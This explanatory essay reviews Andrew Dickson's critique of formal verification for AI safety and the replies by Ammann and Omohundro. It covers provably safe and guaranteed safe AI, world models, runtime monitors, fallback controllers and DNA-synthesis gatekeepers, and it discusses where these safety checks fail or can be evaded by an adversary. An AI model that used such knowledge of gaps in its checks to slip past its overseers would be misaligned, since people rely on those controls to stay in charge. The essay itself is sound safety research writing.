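# Andrew Dickson's critique of formal verification for AI safety

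## The proposals for provably safe AI

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is about proposals to make advanced AI systems safe by mathematical proof. It appeared on 20 August 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't provide rules complete enough to deduce what an AI system will do in the world. He concludes that readers should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI.

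The body of Dickson's essay presents five challenges, ranging from the gap between symbols and physical things to the difficulty of checking that a machine matches its proof. He aims them mainly at two papers, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The papers share two authors and much of their outlook, but they differ in how strong a guarantee they offer, and the force of Dickson's objections depends heavily on which guarantee is being considered.

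### Proof and testing

Formal verification uses logical deduction to prove that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. For example, a program might drive two motors in a machine whose gearbox breaks if they turn in opposite directions. The program accepts six commands: forward, reverse and stop for each motor. The property to prove is that the program never sets one motor to forward while the other is set to reverse.

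The proof has two steps. First, both motors are off at start-up, so the property holds. Second, each command that would start a motor checks the other motor's setting and does nothing if the two would conflict, so if the property holds before a command, it still holds afterward. The property therefore holds after every possible sequence of commands.

A tester who doesn't look inside the program can only run some sequences and watch what happens. There are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, sequences of just twenty commands, and any of them may trigger a fault. Tegmark and Omohundro make the general point that tests can prove the presence of problems but not their absence. Testing also relies on hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. A tester may conclude that the car probably fails less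 than once in a million miles, but that could stop being true if other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

Proofs also depend on assumptions. The motor proof covers the settings that the program chooses, but not a relay that sticks and keeps a motor turning after the program has switched it off. To cover that, an engineer would also have to describe the relay mathematically, and the conclusion would be only as accurate as that description. Most of the dispute over provably safe AI is about this further step.

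### Code that carries its proof

Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. They consider the usual safety method, fine-tuning models towards human preferences, valuable but inadequate, because malicious users can find ways around the training or run openly available models without safeguards. They want designs that stay safe even when a superintelligent adversary attacks them.

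The central element is proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program of this kind comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications, and whoever receives the program can check the proof before running it. Early uses dealt with modest properties, such as a program's handling data of the right type. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to the behaviour of AGI itself, and they divide the work into four tasks:

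1. discover the algorithms and knowledge that the system needs;
2. write the specification;
3. generate code that meets it;
4. prove that the code does so.

Machine learning already does the first task well, though it leaves the result inside an opaque neural network. People should keep control of the second, with help from AI. The third and fourth have taken enormous effort when people have done them by hand, as with seL4, a small operating-system core with a full proof of correctness. The proposal depends on AI being able to do them instead. A proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check, and a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of code. People would therefore need to understand the specification and trust the checker, but not understand the proof or the AI that produced it.

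The paper acknowledges that one part of its plan is controversial, which is that the deployed systems would mostly not be neural networks, because their workings are too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would either write conventional code directly or extract an algorithm from a trained network. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example of extraction. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to turn the algorithm it had learned into Python code. With the verification language Dafny, they proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Specifying correctness was easy because addition has an exact definition, unlike a property such as "harms nobody".

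Proofs help only if something checks them, so the plan also needs hardware that will not run unproved code. All makers of sufficiently powerful chips would have to build them this way, under safety standards that society agrees on, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before they sell a drug. Other devices, such as drones and laboratory machines, would also check for a valid proof before each action.

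Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the whole scheme with a bioterrorism scenario that they take from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group uses AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, releases the virus from AGI-controlled drones and spreads its message through social media bots. Provably safe infrastructure, they argue, could stop this attack at every stage:

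- The AI that designs molecules would output only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans.
- Data centre chips would run only certified programs, and chip factories would sell no chips without safety checks.
- DNA synthesisers would not operate, and drones would not fly, without a proof of safety.
- Bots could not manipulate the media, because taking part would require proof of being human.

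These stages require very different proofs. A chip that checks a certificate before it runs a program needs a proof about circuits and cryptography, and engineers have used automated provers on chip designs since about 2000. A system that outputs only molecules safe for humans needs a mathematical account of what molecules do to human bodies. Both appear in the same sentence and are treated alike.

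Their strongest claim is that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They conclude that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. They also argue that no other approach is adequate, starting from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

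The theorem guarantees a violation only in some mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. Whether the violation can occur in an actual laboratory depends on how well the axioms describe the laboratory. Likewise, a proof of safety rules out a disaster only as far as its axioms are true of the machine and its surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro know this, though their main argument shows little of this caution. Among the research problems at the end of their paper, they ask for methods to prove that bad outcomes have probabilities below set limits, and they name as a key challenge the errors that arise when one approximates a physical system as a computation.

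### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro. David "davidad" Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting. The paper defines guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) as a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model.

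One of the paper's examples, the screening of DNA orders, shows how the parts work together. An AI system proposes a sequence for synthesis but never acts on the world directly. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification sets a conservative limit on the risk of harmful use. The verifier then tries to show that, according to the world model, the risk from this sequence is below the limit. If it succeeds, it can issue a proof certificate, a record that anyone can check by machine, and the order goes ahead. If it fails, the synthesiser does nothing.

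Dalrymple and colleagues do not need to replace neural networks with conventional code, because an output can be verified even if the system that produced it remains a black box. They also recommend monitoring the system after deployment for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. The backup matters in cases such as a moving car, where switching the controller off would be dangerous.

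Because nobody has a perfect model of the world, the authors want the mathematics to include two kinds of uncertainty. Where evidence supports probabilities, the world model can be a distribution over candidate theories, each weighted by how well it fits the data, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Uncertainty is "Knightian" when there is no sound basis for any particular probability. The authors handle this kind with nondeterminism, in which the model lists a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. For example, a model of a street might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at any speed up to some maximum, and a car's plan would pass only if it avoided a collision in every case. The authors suggest this treatment for human behaviour in particular, because a model that predicted people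 accurately would itself amount to an AGI.

A footnote gives a simple calculation of what a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose there is reason to believe that the world model errs with probability at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows the system to be safe for n steps relative to the model. Then one should believe that the system will be safe in the real world with probability at least

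(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, this comes to about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The proof doesn't establish ε, which has to come from evidence about the world, so the formula shows the dependence on the model but doesn't remove it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

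| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect, with a full audit by human experts | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want |
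| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The strength of a safety guarantee depends most on the verifier's level. The lower levels include ordinary tests and automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At level 8, the verifier can measure, after a finite run, how much of the system's range it has not covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A full formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero, relative to the world model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Level 0 is on the scale but falls outside GS AI, which by definition requires some kind of quantitative guarantee. Developers can also mix levels within one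 system, for example by modeling its sensors rigorously and its social surroundings more loosely.

Dalrymple was meanwhile trying to get such a system built, as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original aim, which was to use frontier AI to help people build a "gatekeeper" that keeps an autonomous AI agent within agreed limits, and to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. An early revision widened the acceptable guarantees to verifier levels 7 to 9, which allowed some estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of infinite computation.

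### Two strengths of promise

Tegmark and Omohundro treat safety as close to all or nothing. Either a proof exists and the harm cannot happen, or there is a hole that an adversary may find. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he meant "provable" in the strong sense, of harm that is "impossible according to the laws of physics", but he ended with the milder demand that the law forbid AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues will accept a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows, each relative to a stated model. They describe GS AI and its alternatives as a portfolio of complementary efforts, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI".

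A critic can refute a claim that harm is impossible by finding one physical route to harm that the model leaves out. To refute a claim that the risk is below one in a million, the critic must also show that such omissions are more likely than the bound allows. The probabilistic claim is therefore easier to defend, but it is less useful to anyone facing an adversary who will search for the omission.

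The later paper is still ambitious, however. Its examples include household robots that ensure no harm comes to humans, and an AI agent whose geoengineering plans "verifiably stabilise the climate system". Dickson understandably treats the two papers as one programme, given this ambition and their shared authors. But when he says advocates believe proofs can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%, he supports this by quoting Tegmark and Omohundro's passage about an AGI that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons.

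## Dickson's case against real-world guarantees

Dickson knows of no engineered system that has been proven safe in the real world. Companies sell DNA synthesisers with no guarantee that the machines can't make smallpox, and drones fly without proof that they won't crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if AI posed no danger, so he argues that several examples should come to mind if they were remotely practical. Structural engineers model the forces on a bridge, but they treat the results as estimates. He therefore thinks people should be sceptical by default of anyone who promises more.

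Proofs have been rare partly because people had to write them by hand, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do that work. The past scarcity of proofs is therefore only limited evidence against real-world guarantees. With his five challenges, Dickson tries to show that easily produced proofs would not be enough to provide them.

### Proofs about symbols

The first challenge is that a proof applies to symbols and rules, not to a machine in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson answers that nobody today can model physical or social systems this way.

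Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a commercial verification tool, Questa PropCheck, during development. According to Dickson, the tool guaranteed that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not cover the physical process of landing, or even rule out a short circuit or a defective transistor stopping the computer.

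Dickson gets one detail wrong. The passage he quotes, from Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, describes a check on the design of a digital circuit. The circuit was in a configurable chip that processed images for the lander's navigation system, which compared a camera's view with stored pictures of the landing area. A separate processor ran alongside the chip, and Hupcey and Campbell do not say that anyone verified its software. JPL engineers had formally checked parts of the flight software on an earlier rover, Curiosity, so Dickson's description would fit that mission better.

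The correction helps his argument, because the proof covered even less of the mission than he thought. The article is also marketing. Campbell is a product manager at Siemens EDA, which makes the tool. Siemens' *Pro Tip* (2022), a version of the same text, ends by saying that other builders of Mars landers will probably need these technologies too. The article's promise of a "bug-free" design holds only for the properties the engineers wrote down and the inputs they declared legal.

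Dickson then estimates how much perfect software would help. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. At those rates, 50 out of 100 missions would fail, ten of them because of software, so verification that prevented all ten would still leave 40 failures.

Even that is generous to verification, because a proof shows only that software meets its specification. Prokop (2024), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, examined 55 serious software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft. In 40% of them, developers had left out code that could have averted the incident, because of missing requirements, unanticipated situations or a poor understanding of the real world. A proof that the code meets its requirements may not reveal such gaps. If the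 same share held for the ten Mars failures, verification would prevent about six of them, and the failure rate would fall only to 44%. This is a rough illustration, since Prokop's sample also includes medical devices and a power grid, and engineers who write a formal specification sometimes notice what is missing from it.

The probable cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander, launched in January 1999, shows how this can happen. Leveson explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that sensors in the lander's legs were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not describe this signal, so the programmers did not allow for it. The software probably treated it as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second. The code could have been proved to meet its written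 requirements, and the lander would still have crashed. Leveson found that in most of the five spacecraft accidents she studied, the components had worked as specified and the way they behaved together caused the disaster.

This history supports Dickson's distinction between correct code and a safe landing, but it also helps his opponents' case. The engineers knew about the false signal. If they had included it in a model of the lander and checked the software against that model, they could have found the fault before launch. GS AI depends on models of this kind, so the dispute is about how much of the world such models can cover.

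Dickson uses self-driving cars to judge whether real-world guarantees are feasible, since developers have invested heavily in them and they are simpler than the AI threats he has in mind. He quotes Seshia and colleagues, who point out in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* that a modeller may not know how many people and vehicles will be near the car, let alone how they will behave. It may also be impossible to specify formally what the car's vision system should do. For instance, nobody has formally defined which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Dickson's first limitation is therefore that there will be no strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best there may be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour, over short periods.

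Dickson admits that this will seem obvious to many people in applied mathematics. He thinks it needs saying because Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are inadequate when an adversary is looking for dangerous inputs. He reasons that if approximate assurances aren't enough against such an adversary, the advocates need the strong guarantees he thinks they cannot have.

### Harms that are hard to model or define

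The second challenge concerns the threats themselves. In the DNA screening example of Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier must show that the risk from a proposed sequence is below a limit. Dickson points out that a sequence can do harm in many ways. It might encode a new virus, or someone might insert it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even for viruses alone, he says, predicting the effect precisely requires simulating the virus and a complete human body over several years.

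To show how distant that is, he cites a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms. He later mistakenly calls it a human cell, but Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled a bacterium with a reduced genome of 493 genes. Such a cell contains roughly two billion atoms, as the chemist Zan Luthey-Schulten, one of the team, told NVIDIA, but the model tracked concentrations and chemical reactions, not individual atoms. Both points put a simulated human body further away than he suggests.

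In March 2026, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues reported a newer simulation of the same bacterium in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, covering its whole life cycle, including growth and division. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the 105-minute cycle took six days to compute on two graphics processors. Over repeated runs, the length of the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, but the model still averaged over the movements of individual molecules. At the same speed, one year of one cell's life would take about 82 years to compute. Dickson puts the human body at 36 trillion cells, and each is far more complicated than this bacterium.

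The new simulation also shows why more computing power alone would not produce certainty. Chance affects chemical events inside a cell, so every simulated cell turned out differently. A faithful model of a body would also give a range of outcomes, which researchers could use to calculate the probability of harm but rarely to rule it out.

Still, a safety check requires far less than a whole-body simulation. An engineer can show that a bridge will stand without predicting the movement of every atom in it. Dickson makes a good case that nobody can predict exactly what an arbitrary new virus will do, but that doesn't rule out proving something narrower and still useful about a DNA synthesiser. The defenders rely heavily on that difference.

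His other example is harder to answer in this way. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's replies can't be used for misinformation. The recipient might post a reply on social media, put it into a political speech or email it to anyone, so the developer doesn't know whose minds to model. It is also unclear what counts as misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and Dickson asks whether such a picture is misinformation or fact. Better biology or faster computers wouldn't settle that, because a verifier can't check a safety specification that leaves misinformation undefined.

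His second limitation is that there will be no strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model formally. He thinks these include most or all of the gravest threats, because every serious threat eventually involves an AI system interacting with people and other complex surroundings. This is a large generalisation from two examples. It holds best where the harm works through human bodies or minds, and less well where a machine could block an earlier step, such as access to a device.

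### Missing data and late help

The third challenge is that even a perfect model of human biology would require data on the state of the body being modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem in a footnote. They write that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone and must come from observation, with uncertainty treated conservatively. Dickson complains that they say no more about it, although collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

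He illustrates the difficulty with a brain map that scientists at Google published in 2024. It covered one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, with roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and it took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a full brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. The software that traced the cells made errors that people had to correct by hand, and they had done this for only a few hundred cells by the time of publication. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought a map of an entire human brain was unlikely within the next few decades.

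Dickson could have added that the team had to cut up the tissue to map it, and that the result describes one person's brain at one moment, while a proof that a virus is harmless would have to hold for everyone who might catch it. But a toxicologist can set a cautious dose limit without a map of anybody's brain, so the example shows how much work a complete physical description takes, not that every safety judgement needs one. The third limitation is that the data needed for strong real-world guarantees will be unavailable for most AI threats in the near term.

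In his fourth challenge, Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help find proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope, but says that writing the model and the specification, which comes first, is harder. He saw no sign in 2024 that AI systems would soon produce complete and usable rules for physics, or gather the data needed to model human biology. He also quotes Tegmark and Omohundro's concession that an AI may need to reach at least the level of AGI before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code. Some researchers say it would already be too late by then.

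Dickson doubts that AGI, which he takes to mean AI at the level of a human expert, would be enough to produce real-world guarantees. Human experts have already put something like millions of hours into physics, biological modelling, brain scanning and proof systems without getting close to such guarantees, so he doubts that several orders of magnitude more experts of the same quality would transform the field soon. He argues that major help from AI, if it comes at all, will come with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human experts.

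This is a weaker argument than the ones about biology. No science has ever had a thousandfold increase in expert labour, and past progress by a much smaller workforce is weak evidence of what such an increase would achieve. AI also improves unevenly, so a system might become very good at formal modelling before it matches experts at everything else. AI's achievements since 2024 are therefore better evidence on this point than the definition of AGI.

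### Matching a proof to a machine

Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to help rival companies or governments cooperate, because relying on a certificate should take only "minimal trust". Dickson's fifth challenge is that a buyer has no simple way of knowing that the machine in front of them is the one the certificate describes.

Dickson imagines a DNA synthesiser that comes with a flawless proof. To rely on the proof, the buyer would have to know that the machine's wires and transistors match the design, and that it has no manufacturing defects or secret back doors. Checking this might require taking the machine apart down to its smallest components. The inspector would also need detailed design documents, and giving outsiders that access creates its own security risks. The user of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything, and so cannot tell whether the system that answers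 is the one the proof covers.

The fifth limitation Dickson lists is that guarantees about physical systems will need intensive and continuous physical inspection. He thinks inspectors of AI systems would have to see the hardware, the source code and the tools used to build them, and he doesn't expect the leading AI companies to agree to this.

This objection would remain even if scientists solved all the modelling problems. A valid certificate would still have some value, because a buyer would no longer have to trust the designer's reasoning, only that the machine matches its design, and inspectors can look for evidence of that. But Dickson is right that "minimal trust" is too optimistic a description of the trust still required.

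### Do advocates promise zero failures?

Dickson sets this high standard of proof because he thinks most advocates are promising failure rates of effectively 0%. In a comment on the essay, Agustín Martinez-Suñé objected that GS AI aims only for a bound on the probability of harm, and that its verifier doesn't have to produce a formal proof. Martinez-Suñé added that the ambitious goal would be useful for judging current methods even if its most advanced version turned out to be impossible.

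Martinez-Suñé is right about what Dalrymple and colleagues wrote. Dickson replied, fairly, that Tegmark and Omohundro hardly mention probability before the end of their paper. He conceded that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss probabilities "quite a bit", but argued that their most interesting applications would still need certainty or something very close to it. A synthesiser that makes a bioweapon 1% of the time is of little interest, because a single failure could be catastrophic and people will try to cause one. He asked for an example of a guarantee well short of 100% that would still be worth having against an AI threat.

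A percentage can measure either how often a machine fails when somebody tries to misuse it or how likely it is that any way of misusing it exists. If a synthesiser wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous orders, an attacker who places 100 orders, each with an independent chance of getting through, has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If there is instead a 90% probability that no dangerous order could ever get past the check, the attacker's chance of success is at most 10%, however many orders they place. The second guarantee is well short of certainty and has the lower percentage (90% against 99%), but it gives much better protection against this attacker.

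Dickson has a better reply in the same comment. He suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would require nearly as much modelling as one with almost 100%, because both would need extremely detailed simulations of the AI system and the world. But this argument depends on his earlier assumption that detailed simulation is the only way to get a guarantee, and he invited readers to suggest another way.

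A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for research on AI alignment, objected more broadly that Dickson treats the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same as Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims and doesn't engage with it. The commenter found his criticism of those claims somewhat reasonable, if very uncharitable, but said that he also attacks grander versions of the real proposals. They said the proposal for DNA, for example, was to check narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain known pathogens, rather than to simulate whole human bodies to show whether a sequence was safe.

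The first part of this complaint is largely justified. Dickson quotes Dalrymple and colleagues several times but says almost nothing about how they treat uncertainty or about their graded levels of assurance. When Martinez-Suné brought up these levels, Dickson replied that even level 0 technically counts as GS AI, which is wrong.

The charge that Dickson invented a grander proposal is less fair. Dalrymple and colleagues' own DNA example requires a world model that relates molecular structures to disease, not just a list of known pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and ask for designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson was entitled to test those claims as stated, but he mistakenly treated the failure of the broadest claims as refuting the narrower ones too.

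### What Dickson accepts

Dickson still expects formal verification to help make self-driving cars and drones safer, partly because onboard systems will generate and check proofs in real time about their approximate models of the world. He thinks such improvements will prevent thousands of deaths a year in car accidents, but they won't prove that a car can't crash.

He also wants developers to keep verifying the code of the most powerful AI systems. Such systems may soon run power plants and water treatment works, where an internal bug could do great damage. He concludes that researchers must look beyond formal verification for protection against the gravest threats.

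In his reply to Martinez-Suñé, Dickson said he would love to see researchers work out what the lower levels of the GS AI scales could deliver. He guessed that the results would look much like existing safety methods, such as training on human feedback and empirical studies of bad behaviour, but thought the exercise might also produce some workable new ones.

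## The defenders' case for guarantees from imperfect models

In each of his first three challenges, Dickson assumes that a guarantee about the world requires a precise simulation of it, started from complete data. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, rejected this assumption early in 2025 in her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. But she argues that an inexact model can still support a true conclusion about safety if all its errors are on the side of caution. She doesn't claim that GS AI will definitely succeed, only that it deserves serious investment.

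### Bounds instead of predictions

Ammann wants world models to be sound overapproximations, which allow for everything the real system can do, and usually for more. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction can be true without giving the exact temperature.

Suppose a cabinet of electrical equipment must stay below 50°C. A thermometer accurate to within one degree reads 25°C, and the engineers are confident that the equipment can't heat the cabinet by more than 2 degrees a minute. After ten minutes, the temperature is at most

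26 + (10 × 2) = 46°C.

The engineers don't know the exact starting temperature, how hard the equipment will work or how well the room is ventilated. The cabinet may reach only 31°C, but the bound is still correct. This answers part of Dickson's third challenge, about missing data. With less data, the model must allow for a wider range of possibilities, but a proof may still be possible.

A model can also be too cautious to be useful. If the engineers could show only that the temperature would rise by no more than 5 degrees a minute, the same calculation would give 76°C, and they couldn't certify a cabinet that was in fact safe. In comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro gave the example of a program that has to bound x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into smaller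 pieces tightens the bound, and Omohundro expects AI theorem provers to do much better.

Models can also leave out detail. Ammann mentions a table tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. She admits that this approximation has no certified error bound. The example therefore shows that a simplified model can work well, which Dickson never denied, but not that anyone can prove such a model sound.

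### The risk outside the proof

The conclusion about the cabinet depends on the limit of 2 degrees a minute. If a fault makes the equipment heat the cabinet by 3 degrees a minute, the temperature could reach 56°C even though the arithmetic is correct.

The following illustration, which is not taken from either side, shows how much this can matter. Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows when the model is sound, and let δ be the probability that the model is unsound. The sound case contributes at most ε to the risk, and the unsound case at most δ, so

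total risk ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the bound is about 1.0001%. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it. The proof says nothing about δ. (In the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, ε stands for the model's error, which is δ here.)

The bound is pessimistic because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but an adversary will look for the situations where it does.

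Ammann replies that every safety strategy relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that GS AI at least makes its assumptions explicit so people can examine them. This is better than leaving them hidden in training data, but it doesn't show that δ is small.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more directly that good models are feasible. The most worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they reason, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. However, the safety model has to cover every plan that might succeed, which could be much harder than predicting the results of one successful plan, as the AI needs to do.

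### Monitors and fallback controllers

The monitoring and backup that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would reduce the risk from a wrong model. In the cabinet, a runtime monitor would detect a rise of 3 degrees in one minute, more than the model allows, in time to cut the power. If a monitor caught nine out of ten such errors in time, the 1% in the illustration would fall to 0.1%.

Shorter time horizons help too. The engineers can't certify the cabinet for twenty minutes, because the bound would be 66°C, but they can certify it for ten and then start again from a new reading. Dickson had said guarantees would at best cover short periods. Ammann thinks this would barely weaken the proposal even if true, and she describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture to show why.

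The design pairs an advanced controller, which may be an AI that nobody understands, with a simple and conservative one. The verifier has to show only that the next step or two will leave the system in a state from which the simple controller can still make it safe, not that the advanced controller will always be safe.

Suppose the cabinet's simple controller cuts the power, after which the temperature can rise by at most 2°C. Any temperature below 48°C is then recoverable. If the cabinet might be at 45°C, the AI can run for another minute, since the worst result is 47°C. If it might be at 46.5°C, another minute could take it to 48.5°C, so the simple controller cuts the power at once. Checks that look one minute ahead can therefore keep the cabinet safe indefinitely, as long as the heating limit holds and the thermometer works.

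Monitors and fallbacks require a safe state to return to and a warning before the harm is done. Nobody can recall a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, and switching off a chatbot doesn't undo a lie that somebody already believes. They are therefore most useful for machines such as power grids and vehicles, and least useful for some of the threats that worry Dickson most.

Aviation provides a real example of a proof based on a simplified model. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2015 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University proved that such advice is safe under specific geometric conditions. They compared these conditions with the advice from a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the advice conflicted with them.

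The team assumed that the aircraft responds as instructed, starting within a set time and accelerating at least as hard as the advice requires, so they didn't need a model of the pilot's brain. But crews don't always comply. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An older system had told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Even a valid proof would not have covered that flight if it assumed compliance.

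### Three ways to check DNA

Ammann agrees with Dickson that precisely predicting a virus's effects, such as how often an infected person will cough, would take an impossibly detailed simulation of the body. But she argues that showing a virus can't infect humans at all is a much smaller task. A researcher would pair each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. Ten viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, for instance, would make 30,000 pairs to check.

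Omohundro described an even simpler version in a comment on Ammann's post. Something like a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesiser from making anything else. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. His version is narrower than the bioterrorism scenario in their paper, which also requires proofs that new molecules are safe.

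| Method | What a pass would guarantee | Useful work it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-body simulation | The virus does not harm the simulated body during the simulated period | Little, since it could tell harmful viruses from useful ones |
| Viral-entry test | No modelled pair of proteins lets the virus into a human cell | Some gene therapies, which have to enter cells |
| Approved list | The machine makes only sequences that a board has judged safe | All new sequences, until the board approves them |

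Each guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its model and on the machine working as described. The whole-body simulation is far out of reach, and Ammann says her own scheme is too hard for current capabilities. The approved list is much more practical, because comparing a requested sequence with a list is a simple computation. But the proof would not show that the board judged correctly, or that nobody could join two approved sequences into a dangerous one.

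Ammann's test isn't sound for harms other than viral infection. It could pass the gene for a toxin that damages cells from outside, or a virus that attacks only crops. It could also pass DNA that somebody meant to insert into human cells with CRISPR, Dickson's other example of harm. The test as she describes it could even miss some human viruses, because its model is restricted to pairs of proteins. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, and herpes simplex needs several of its own proteins to work together. Researchers could add these mechanisms to the model only if they already knew about them.

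Ammann recognises that the test would block valuable therapies and suggests a further step. Researchers would look for an antibody against each protein the test flagged, and synthesisers would block only the sequences for which no antibody could work. Monitoring stations would check for the remaining threats, and clinics would make the antibodies when they were needed. This would allow more useful work but weaken the guarantee, because a dangerous virus could pass and safety would depend on detecting it and treating people in time.

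### Physics and design rules

Omohundro argues more broadly that engineers can choose what they have to prove. He says developers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can write programs whose safety is easy to prove. This is his answer to the common objection that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. He wants engineers to design physical systems the same way.

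He also disputes Dickson's claim that physics lacks a complete set of rules. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity describe everything in ordinary human experience. These theories hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas chemical bonds involve fewer than ten. The remaining gaps in physics concern conditions such as those near black holes, which an attacker would find extremely hard to create.

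Nor does a proof have to simulate these laws moment by moment. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy E stays constant:

½mv² + ½kx² = E,

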